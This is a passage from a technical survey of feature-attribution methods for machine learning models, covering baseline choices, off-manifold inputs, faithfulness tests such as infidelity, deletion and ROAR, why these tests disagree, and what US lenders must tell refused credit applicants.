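Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they reset up to ten of each applicant's features to the mean, in order of their attributions. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional order. This is unsurprising, because for a linear score the interventional value is exactly the change that such a reset produces. But that change is also what a refused applicant would want to know.

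They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only one of them. However, this test measures how well a ranking recovers the simulated biology, not how well it describes the model. Faithfulness is about the model, so interventional scores are the better choice as long as the model's outputs on artificial records are meaningful enough to average.

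### Records that could not exist

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data in which the software keeps "marital status = never married" but draws "relationship = husband" from another row. This creates an off-manifold input, a record unlike any that could occur in the real data. If one column is the product of two others, as in an example from Kumar and colleagues, changing it alone almost always creates such a record, because the column no longer equals that product.

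Training corrects a model's errors only on records in the training data, so its output for an impossible record such as a never-married husband may depend mostly on how it happens to extrapolate. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model could match the true function perfectly on real data and still have very different Shapley values, only because the two functions differ elsewhere.

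Frye and colleagues measured how often the scores were wrong in a case with a known answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model detected these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the five largest scores to the first five features. The interventional scores did not do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional scores were wrong far less often. The interventional operator mixed values from records of both kinds, which created new outliers that the model also responded to.

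People can also exploit this weakness. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real records but behaved differently on artificial ones. The resulting Shapley values showed no contribution from the sensitive feature.

One reply is that the model's outputs on impossible records are still outputs of the function it computes. Deployed models receive such records because clerks mistype entries and sensors fail. Suppose the second sensor on the machine breaks and reads −1. The conditional score of 0.5 might lead an engineer to expect a different prediction, but the prediction would stay the same, as the interventional score of 0 implies.

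This reply works for questions about what would happen if someone changed an input. It is weaker for explaining why the model flagged a particular outlier, because that outlier is then compared with many artificial ones. It also does little for the people harmed by Slack and colleagues' models, which decided every real case by race.

### Removing part of a signal

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, note that a stretch of signal has no natural "off" state, and that the choice of what replaces it often dominates the explanation. The simplest replacement is a flat line, but on an ECG this can mean a stopped heart or a loose electrode, and on a vibration sensor, that the machine is off. A flat segment may also create sudden jumps at its edges, which a model could mistake for a real event.

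Random noise avoids the flat line but may resemble the signal from a worn bearing. A spectral surrogate, an artificial signal with the same mix of frequencies as the original, looks more natural. But a model that relies only on those frequencies may give the same output as before, so the segment gets a score near zero even though the model uses it.

Software can also fill the gap from neighbouring times, for instance by drawing a straight line between the values on either side. Filling one sample at a time has the same weakness as resetting single voltages, and every score could be close to zero. Filling a whole QRS complex erases the spike, but the trace then shows a heartbeat without its main contraction.

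The most realistic option is to have a second model generate a new segment that fits the rest of the recording, as Menadjiev and colleagues do. The explanation then depends on the quality of that second model. A good generator can also put back the evidence it was supposed to remove. If every heartbeat in a recording is abnormal in the same way, a generator that uses the other beats will probably produce another abnormal one, and the prediction will barely change. The same problem arises with the two agreeing sensors.

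### Categories, missing entries and real zeros

Tables often store a category as several columns of zeros and ones, known as one-hot columns. A lender might have one column each for "owns", "rents" and "other", with a 1 in exactly one of them. Setting a renter's 1 to zero produces an applicant with no housing status. Replacing all three columns with their means produces fractions, such as 0.5 for "owns" and 0.4 for "rents". Drawing a replacement for each column separately can produce an applicant who both owns and rents. Drawing the three replacements together and giving the columns a single score is safer. Aas and colleagues propose combining the Shapley values of dependent features into groups. This makes the result easier to read, but it doesn't undo the effect of any impossible records used to compute the values.

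Missing entries cause a different problem. Suppose a hospital fills in a missing potassium result with the training mean before running its model. If the baseline is also the mean, ablation and Integrated Gradients give potassium a score of zero. With any other baseline, potassium can get a large score even though nobody carried out the test, and a doctor reading the explanation can't tell that the result was filled in. Some tables add a column that records whether the result was missing. Sampling replacement values for the two columns separately can then create a patient who had no test but has a high result. The missing-result column may deserve its own score, because doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about.

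Zero represents a removed value poorly when it is also a real reading. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a category coded as 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 0 is one of the categories. Similarly, zero missed payments is a favourable fact about a borrower.

A zero baseline can also make scores depend on units. Suppose a model's output is a tenth of the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20°C the output is 2, and with a baseline of 0°C the temperature gets a score of 2. If the table instead stores this temperature in Fahrenheit, as 68°F, and the baseline is 0°F (about −18°C), the score becomes 3.8. One of Sundararajan and Najmi's axioms is that scores should not depend on units, and a method can satisfy it only if the user converts the baseline along with the data.

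They also see the baseline as a way to fit an explanation to its reader. A lender can choose a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so age scores zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

### How much does the baseline matter in practice?

Haug and colleagues tested six baselines on five tabular datasets covering phone motion, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam and reoffending. They used four attribution methods: KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, and two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which pass differences from a baseline back through the layers. For each combination, they replaced the highest-scored features with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found. A steep fall suggests that the attribution found features that mattered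 to the model.

The baseline made a large difference with all four methods, and none was best everywhere. Four generally did well:

- a constant value;
- an average over a sample of training rows;
- the original row with bell-curve noise added;
- a blurred row, in which each value blends with its neighbours.

Blurring makes sense for pixels, but the order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary, so Haug and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 random orders. They had also standardised the numeric columns, so a constant of zero would have been each column's mean. This may be why such a simple baseline did well.

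The other two baselines, which drew each value uniformly from the column's range or used the record furthest from the one being explained, often did no better than a random one. Uniform draws had done well in earlier work on images. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the closer they are to the real data, since uniform draws can produce very odd rows and the furthest record may be an outlier, but they leave a proper test to later work. Their own test filled the removed features with noise, so its results also depend on a removal operator.

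*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) reports less encouraging results for Integrated Gradients on tables and images. The tasks included finding changes that would improve a person's outcome and detecting features a model should not be using. A baseline of zeros was generally worse than one made of each feature's minimum value, but both often performed little better than random guessing. The paper concludes that knowing the right baseline in advance requires strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

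## How is faithfulness tested by changing the inputs?

Anyone who can run the pump's model can check an attribution by changing the readings. Nearly all automatic tests of faithfulness work this way. The tester scores the features, alters some features, runs the model again, and compares the change in its output with the change the scores implied. The tester doesn't have to know the correct scores or judge whether the explanation looks sensible.

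The tests differ in how they choose which features to alter and whether they use the size of the scores or only their order. Most need a removal operator, so they too may run the model on off-manifold inputs.

### Tests that use the size of the scores

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, measures how well the scores predict changes in the output:

INFD = E_I [ ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ].

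I is a random list of amounts to subtract from the features. The sum is the fall in output that the scores imply, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. A lower result is better, 0 is perfect, and there is no upper limit. The result is in squared units of the output, so it can be used to compare explanations of one model but not explanations of two models with different outputs.

The formula requires scores per unit of each feature, such as gradients. Scores from ablation, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are already contributions to the output, so the tester resets some features to the baseline and adds up their scores. Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing the two kinds of score.

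The tester also has to choose the distribution of I, and this can decide which method wins. In the pump example, input times gradient and ablation gave (4, 2, 0), while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values gave (3, 1, 0). Their infidelities depend on which readings return to average:

| Readings reset | (4, 2, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, each equally often | 0 | 0.67 |
| All three together | 4 | 0 |
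| Each with probability ½ | 1 | 0.5 |

Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the way inputs are changed determines which attribution methods score best on infidelity. Resetting features one at a time favours ablation, while resetting all of them together favours any method that satisfies completeness. Very small changes to single features favour the gradient, and resetting random sets of features drawn with KernelSHAP's weights favours Shapley values. An infidelity figure therefore means little unless the tester reports the distribution of the perturbation, I.

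Scores with the lowest possible infidelity are not always sensible. When each reading is reset at random, the lowest infidelity for the pump is 0.31, with scores of (3.25, 1.25, 0.25). Pressure gets 0.25 even though the formula doesn't use it. No list of scores can match the interaction between vibration and temperature exactly, and a small score for pressure happens to reduce the remaining error.

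Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of a squared error. Their measure, usually called faithfulness correlation, is

corr_S ( Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with the features in S at baseline) ),

where S runs over random sets of a fixed size. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't check whether the scores add up to the right total. The size of the sets matters here too. When the tester resets one of the pump's readings at a time, (4, 2, 0) has a correlation of 1 and (3, 1, 0) has 0.98. With two at a time, the figures are 0.87 and 0.94. With many features there are too many sets to try them all, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample may give an inaccurate estimate.

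The faithfulness estimate removes one feature at a time and correlates each feature's score with the resulting fall in the predicted class's probability. Ablation gets a correlation of 1 if the test uses the same baseline and output as ablation did, because the test then repeats the calculation that produced the scores.

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) applies this test to several public tabular datasets. It also proposes a network that multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so a tester can remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero instead of choosing a replacement value. But the network computes every coefficient from the full input, so the removed feature can still affect the output through the other coefficients.

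### Tests that use the order of the scores

In a deletion test, the tester removes features in order, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the model's output after each step. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularised the test for photographs, along with its counterpart, insertion, which starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the highest-scored features first. The result is usually summarised as the area under the curve of the class probability, which lies between 0 and 1. A low area is better for deletion and a high area is better for insertion.

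For the pump, resetting vibration first lowers the output from 4 to 0, and it stays there as the other inputs are reset. Resetting temperature first lowers it only to 2, so vibration should be ranked first. All five methods rank vibration first, temperature second and pressure third, so they all get the same curve, even though their scores add up to 4, 5 or 6. A deletion test uses only the ranking, so any scores in the same order would get the same result.

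A deletion test may not check the whole ranking. Once vibration is at its average, the output is 0 whatever the other two readings are, so an explanation that wrongly ranked pressure above temperature would also get a perfect deletion curve. Insertion exposes the mistake, because restoring vibration, then temperature, then pressure gives outputs of 2, 4 and 4, while restoring pressure before temperature gives 2, 2 and 4.

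Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred photograph, because restoring an oval patch onto a plain grey canvas can make a network detect a balloon. In the deletion test, they replace the removed pixels with a constant colour, because a good network can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real input, whereas insertion starts far from it.

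Comprehensiveness and sufficiency replace the curve with a single cut. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models of text, defines them as

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the top features)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(top features alone),

where p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Both range from −1 to 1. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features ought to hurt the prediction, and sufficiency should be low, because those features alone ought to preserve it. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident when it lost the features that supposedly supported its answer.

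The result depends on how many features count as "top", so *ERASER* also averages it over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. These cut-offs suit long documents, and perhaps recordings with thousands of samples. A table with ten columns is too small for the 1% and 5% cut-offs, because one column is 10% of the features.

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for tabular models, add noise to features instead of removing them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is

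PGI = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ],

where x′ is the input with a little bell-curve noise added to its k highest-ranked features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula but adds the noise to all the other features. Both lie between 0 and 1 when the output is a probability. PGI should be high and PGU low, and Agarwal and colleagues summarise each by the area under its curve over all values of k.

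Adding only a little noise keeps the altered rows close to the real one, but it also limits what the test can detect. The hospital model's output, for example, is flat above a heart rate of 150. A little noise never brings a rate of 170 below 150, so ranking heart rate first does not raise an explanation's PGI score.

The ranges below assume that the model's output is a probability.

| Test | What the tester changes | Better result | Range |
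|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Features chosen by the distribution of I | Low | 0 upwards |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size | High | −1 to 1 |
| Faithfulness estimate | One feature at a time | High | −1 to 1 |
| Deletion | Removes features, highest score first | Low area | 0 to 1 |
| Insertion | Restores features, highest score first | High area | 0 to 1 |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the top features | High | −1 to 1 |
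| Sufficiency | Removes all but the top features | Low | −1 to 1 |
| PGI | Adds noise to the top features | High | 0 to 1 |
| PGU | Adds noise to the other features | Low | 0 to 1 |

### What should the result be compared with?

A steep deletion curve is weak evidence of faithfulness by itself, because many models predict worse whichever features are removed. The basic control is to remove the same number of features in random order. For the pump, the average output over all possible orders is 2, 0.67 and 0 after one, two and three removals, compared with 0, 0 and 0 when vibration is removed first. The gap between these curves measures the advantage of the attribution order.

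Attribution methods sometimes do worse than a random ranking of features. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports this for SHAP and MAPLE, based on insertion scores averaged over its datasets. The test replaced missing features with random numbers from a normal distribution, and that choice, as well as the methods themselves, may have lowered the scores.

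A second control is to remove features in reverse order, lowest score first. If the ranking is good, the output should barely change at first. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) combines the two orders in a degradation score, the average gap between the reverse-order curve and the normal one. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the order made no difference on average. The pump's outputs in reverse order are 4, 2 and 0, so the average gap is 2, or 0.5 as a share of the original output.

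Reverse-order deletion and insertion pass through the same altered inputs in opposite directions if they use the same removal operator. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that the areas under their insertion and deletion curves then carry the same information. However, their deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked features first, so the result doesn't apply to the usual deletion test, as the pump's two possible rankings with vibration first show.

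The tester also has to track the probability of the same class throughout. If a fault detector gives "healthy" a probability of 90%, and then gives "faulty" 90% after one input is removed, a plot of the highest probability would be flat even though the prediction has reversed. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that read table rows as text, follows the originally predicted class while deleting one column's name and value at a time.

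Results can also differ between classes. If a network associates flat signals with healthy machines, replacing part of a healthy recording with zeros may make it more confident, even when the attribution is correct. Baer and colleagues tested two kinds of neural network on four public time-series datasets and found that the same test worked well for some classes and had little effect for others. The replacements that worked best overall often showed the largest differences between classes.

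They suggest subtracting a penalty for such differences. If the average degradation score is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, the overall average of 0.5 looks acceptable, but the full penalty reduces it to 0. I would rather see the two scores reported separately, because a single adjusted number doesn't show which class has the low score.

### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the value used to replace inputs. In one example, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a network was trained to classify breast magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, and deletion tests were then run on 116 scans.

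The network was a transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses learned attention weights to combine them. Poolpol and colleagues could therefore remove a patch without a replacement value, by leaving it out of the attention calculation. They compared this attention masking with three fixed replacements: black and white values well outside the range of the real scans, and the darkest value in each image. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

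| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random order did about as well as any of the explanations, probably because extreme values disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat the random order. Someone who had tried only black patches might have concluded that the heatmaps were worthless.

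The top-ranked method also switches between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, but I wouldn't read much into that. With black patches the two differ by 0.001, and their 95% confidence intervals are more than ten times that wide. The evidence is much stronger that the distance from the random order changes.

Poolpol and colleagues identify a second pitfall, which is that deletion tests favor Grad-CAM over raw attention maps. The tests track the model's output for one class, and Grad-CAM explains one class, whereas a raw attention map is the same for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area under the deletion curve with attention masking (lower is better) rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. Raw attention maps from the last layer scored 0.407. The averaged version also treated negative gradients differently, so the loss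 of class information may not explain the whole change. Comparisons should still at least label which maps are class-specific.

### How much do individual cases vary?

Most published results are averages, which can hide explanations that fail. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, tested a network that predicts grocery sales for 174,685 combinations of shop and product. Kechyn drew 30 of these series at random, ranked the positions in each input by their attribution scores, and removed them in that order and in random order. The deletion and insertion curves plotted the size of the change in the forecast, so a good deletion curve rises quickly and a good insertion curve falls quickly towards zero.

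The attribution order beat the random order by an average of 0.217 in the deletion test (p = 0.00003) and 0.271 in the insertion test (p = 0.003). Both gaps are statistically significant and changed little over five random choices of the background data for SHAP. Those repeats don't measure how much the gaps would change with a different sample of series.

The standard deviations between series were 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion, at least as large as the averages. If the gaps between the attribution order and the random order follow a bell curve, the attribution order would do worse for about one series in five on deletion and one in four on insertion. Kechyn rightly says that the result supports the method across the population of series but does not show that it explains every series equally well. This matters to a shop manager who wants to know why one forecast is high, because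 the manager has to rely on the explanation for that forecast alone.

It is also not entirely clear which explanation the test supports. Kechyn's main proposal divides a forecast among groups of inputs, such as recent trend and promotions, by restoring one group at a time in a fixed order. The test ranked single input positions and depended on a SHAP background, so it seems to have evaluated the SHAP scores that Kechyn uses for plots. Even if those scores did well on the test, that would not show that the grouped contributions are faithful.

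### Removing features and retraining the model

All of these tests run the original model on altered inputs, so its output may fall only because those inputs are unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, but the original network could not use it.

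Their alternative is ROAR, which stands for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every input in the training and test data.
2. In each input, replace a fixed share of the highest-scored features with their average values.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data, and measure its accuracy on the altered test data. Hooker and colleagues repeat this five times and average the results.
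4. Repeat the process for several shares, from 10% to 90%, and compare the accuracies with those after random removal.

Lower accuracy is better, because it suggests that the attribution found features with information that the others could not replace.

Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They ranked the 12 useless features first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features (75% of the total) had been removed.

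Unlike the other tests, ROAR measures whether the removed values contained information that a new model needs to predict the correct answer. Suppose a credit model has mistakenly learned to rely on the applicant's record number. A faithful attribution would rank that number first, but a new model would do just as well without it, so the attribution would fail ROAR. Redundant features, such as the two sensors that always agree, cause the same problem. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed, which is why they remove features in several stages.

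They also warn that some models for tabular data select features during training and ignore the rest. The tester should mask the ignored columns before retraining, or the new model may start to use them.

ROAR also cannot show whether a single explanation, such as one given to a refused applicant, is correct. One applicant's attribution alters one row among thousands, so it has almost no effect on the retrained model's accuracy. The result describes all of a method's explanations for the dataset taken together, so it may support the choice of a method. If the same columns come first in most rows, ROAR is in effect testing a global ranking of columns.

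*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a model retrained on images with pixels removed can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. The same problem can occur with tabular data. Suppose an attribution ranks missed payments first only for applicants who have missed several. ROAR replaces those applicants' values with the average, so the retrained model can learn that an exactly average value means a bad record. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a good attribution look poor.

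Processing a heatmap can also improve its ROAR results without making the explanation more informative. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished heatmaps without using the model or the data, so the processing could not add information about the model. The results often improved, and blurrier maps tended to do better. Their experiments used images, but anyone who smooths a heatmap along a sensor recording before running ROAR should check whether the smoothing alone accounts for any improvement.

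## Why do faithfulness tests disagree, and how can one choose between them?

As the pump's infidelity figures showed, two faithfulness tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even if they differ only in which features they remove. The table below compares each actual fall in output with the sum of the scores for the readings that return to average. The scores were (4, 2, 0) for ablation and (3, 1, 0) for Shapley values:

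| Readings reset | Actual fall | Predicted from ablation | Predicted from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| t | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v, t | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| v, p | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| t, p | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| v, t, p | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Ablation has a mean squared error of 0 over the three single removals, compared with 2/3 for Shapley values, so ablation looks more faithful. The ranking reverses over all seven sets, where the error is 8/7 for ablation and 4/7 for Shapley values. It reverses because ablation is wrong by 2 whenever vibration and temperature are reset together, while Shapley values are wrong by 1 whenever only one of them is reset.

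Because of the interaction term vt, any choice of three scores is wrong by at least 2/3 of a unit for at least one of the seven sets. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a more general result for explanations that approximate a complicated model with a simple one. If the simple model cannot match the complicated one everywhere, an explanation that is accurate over one neighbourhood of inputs always has a large error over some other neighbourhood.

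### Three tests on five datasets

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, looked for such disagreements in tabular classification. They used one artificial dataset and four public ones, covering income, credit, spam and phone motion, and trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. They explained the models with KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients, each with four baselines, and added random scores as a control. They then ranked all the explanations with three tests:

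- PGI, which adds a little noise to the top-ranked features.
- An ablation test, which perturbs features in order of their scores and tracks how the model's performance falls.
- Bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with the shapes produced by the other methods, without running the model on altered inputs.

Barr and colleagues found little agreement between the three rankings and concluded that users have no sound way to pick the most faithful explanation. But in their results, PGI and the ablation test ranked the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on all five datasets. Only four of the 15 explanations in bottleneck distance's top threes were also in theirs. Bottleneck distance ranks an explanation higher the more it resembles the others, so if most of the candidates are poor, it will probably favor a poor one, as Barr and colleagues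 acknowledge.

PGI's results also depended heavily on its settings. On the spam data, which has 57 features, the baseline that ranked first changed twice as the number of perturbed features increased. Under one type of noise, PGI even ranked random scores above Integrated Gradients with a median baseline.

### The three parts of a test

Shanklin and colleagues offer an explanation for why tests disagree. They write a faithfulness test as

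Faith(e) = A [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν,

where e is the explanation. The test has three parts:

1. The comparisons, ν, determine which altered inputs the tester compares with the original.
2. The assessment rule, ℓ, determines what counts as a good result for each comparison.
3. The aggregation rule, A, combines those results into one number, usually by averaging them.

For infidelity, the comparisons are the random changes I, the assessment is the squared gap between the predicted and actual change, negated so that higher is better, and the aggregation is the mean. The two pump tests differ only in their comparisons. Comprehensiveness and PGI also differ in their assessment rules. If perturbing a top-ranked feature raises the output, the explanation's comprehensiveness score falls but its PGI score rises, because PGI ignores the direction of the change.

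Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published tests fit this form, and they sort the tests into three families. The only new test here is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a version of the deletion test.

| Family | What the explanation is taken to claim | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
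| Dependence | Disturbing the top features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | The top features are enough to support the output, or the other features can change without affecting it | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

They also construct a model with four features for which three tests each rank a different explanation first. The output is 20 with all four features present, and adding a feature never lowers it. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Comprehensiveness is measured by removing each explanation's top two features, and sufficiency by keeping only those two.

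| Scores | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first list matches the effects of single removals perfectly, but its top two features produce an output of only 1 when the other two are missing, because their importance comes from combining with those two. Someone who wants a short list of features that supports the prediction by itself therefore needs a different explanation.

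Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because "faithful" means accurate, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A list of scores alone is not a definite claim, because it could be read as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, a ranking, or a way to pick out the few features that matter most. Whether the list is faithful can have a definite answer, but only after someone decides how to read it.

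### Are some tests just bad measurements?

A rival view is that faithfulness is one quantity and that some tests measure it badly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) took this approach to image heatmaps, using the statistics that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. It checked whether the explanation methods ranked in the same order from one image to the next. Sarpong and Commey report that the tests in that paper correlated only weakly with one another, and that a method ranked highest by one test was often ranked lowest by another.

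Shanklin and colleagues reply that because their reconstructions reproduce each published test exactly, the tests define different quantities rather than measuring one quantity with different amounts of error. But two faithfulness formulas that compute different quantities could still be imperfect indicators of the same property. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electronic one measures a resistance, but both are meant to indicate temperature, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

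The pump example supports their position better. The formula is known, every output is exact and the tests cover every intended set, so there is no measurement error to remove. Ablation scores correctly describe single removals, and the ranking reverses only when the tester also uses them to predict joint removals. Anyone who thinks one of the two tests is wrong has to explain why the scores should be taken to describe single removals or joint ones.

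Some tests have faults unrelated to that choice. Barr and colleagues found that when they perturbed the one-hot columns of a categorical variable separately, the model's performance sometimes rose as supposedly important features were perturbed. Treating each categorical variable as a single feature removed much of the problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a similar fault in tests for language models. Some attribution methods spread their scores more widely than others, so a test that perturbs words according to their scores destroys different amounts of information for different methods. The proposed correction adjusts for the expected loss of information.

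It can be hard to tell which kind of problem a test has. Barr and colleagues started with correct explanations of a logistic regression and replaced the scores of a growing share of records with scores from other records. Results on the ablation test got steadily worse, as they should, but results on PGI did not. PGI was probably testing whether the scores described the effects of small changes, which they were not meant to do, although its result looks like a bad measurement. The correct score for each feature was its value times its coefficient, xᵢcᵢ, while PGI adds a little noise, whose effect depends on the coefficient and not on the feature's value. Exchanging scores between records changes the values behind them but not the coefficients, so it should hardly affect PGI on average.

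Another way to judge a test is to see whether it prefers explanations that are known to be better. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) calls this diagnosticity:

D(F) = P(test F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v).

In practice, v is a random explanation and u is a non-random one. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better by this standard than other tests for models of text. The standard is a sensible minimum, because a test that often rates random scores above non-random ones is useless. But it doesn't help us choose between the two pump tests. Swapping the scores for vibration and pressure makes either explanation do far worse on both tests, so both can detect a bad explanation and they disagree only about two reasonable ones.

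*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) instead checked four tests against known explanations, using decision trees because their workings are fully visible. Shanklin and colleagues quote its conclusion that some tests are too unreliable for real use. Such a check gives stronger evidence of bad measurement than disagreement between tests alone, but even a decision tree leaves some room for interpretation. For example, a tree can check an applicant's income but give the same answer whatever the result. Income is then part of the tree's decision path, although changing it has no effect on the answer.

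All eight tests in Shanklin and colleagues' table evaluate explanations using only the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal steps would disagree about what faithfulness means, and comparing these tests could not reveal that disagreement.

Published benchmarks often choose tests for more practical reasons. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used two of the nine faithfulness tests in the Quantus software library because these seemed well suited to tables. One was written for images, so they reshaped each row to make the software treat its features as pixels. It is reasonable to require that a test suit the data, but a suitable test may still not match what a user will take the scores to mean.

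Sarpong and Commey recommend running several different tests and reporting where they disagree. *NObSP* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining neural networks, goes a little further by stating each test's bias towards particular kinds of attribution. Both practices are better than reporting one favourable number. Averaging the results would be a mistake, though, because some tests measure the effect of removing features one at a time and others the effect of removing them together, and the average doesn't measure either effect.

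### What must a lender tell a refused applicant?

The notice that US lenders send to refused applicants is a useful case because the law partly settles what the explanation has to claim. The requirements come from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of them, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* includes these points:

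- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, and must disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant would not see their relevance.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

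Shanklin and colleagues note that these notification requirements stayed in place when the regulation changed substantially in 2026, although the CFPB had withdrawn its separate guidance on complex algorithms in 2025. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the amendments removed the "effects test" from 21 July. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy with unintended discriminatory effects.

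Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way to choose the reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the method. It has four steps:

1. Choose a reference, the profile of an applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Take the difference between the two applicants' log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability.
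3. Divide that difference among the factors with Shapley values, using the reference as the baseline.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

They tried this on a neural network trained on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with a rule that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 25%. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59.5% of the difference in log-odds, and recent credit inquiries for 31.2%.

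Nair and colleagues also combine strongly correlated features into one factor, partly to avoid off-manifold inputs. This can change which reasons the notice lists. For another applicant, the two largest single contributions came from the number of accounts at least 30 days late and the total amount overdue. Combining these measures of late payment makes credit history the second reason. The resulting notice is probably more informative, but a broad group can also hide what the applicant needs to know, such as whether the problem is a high balance or a low credit limit.

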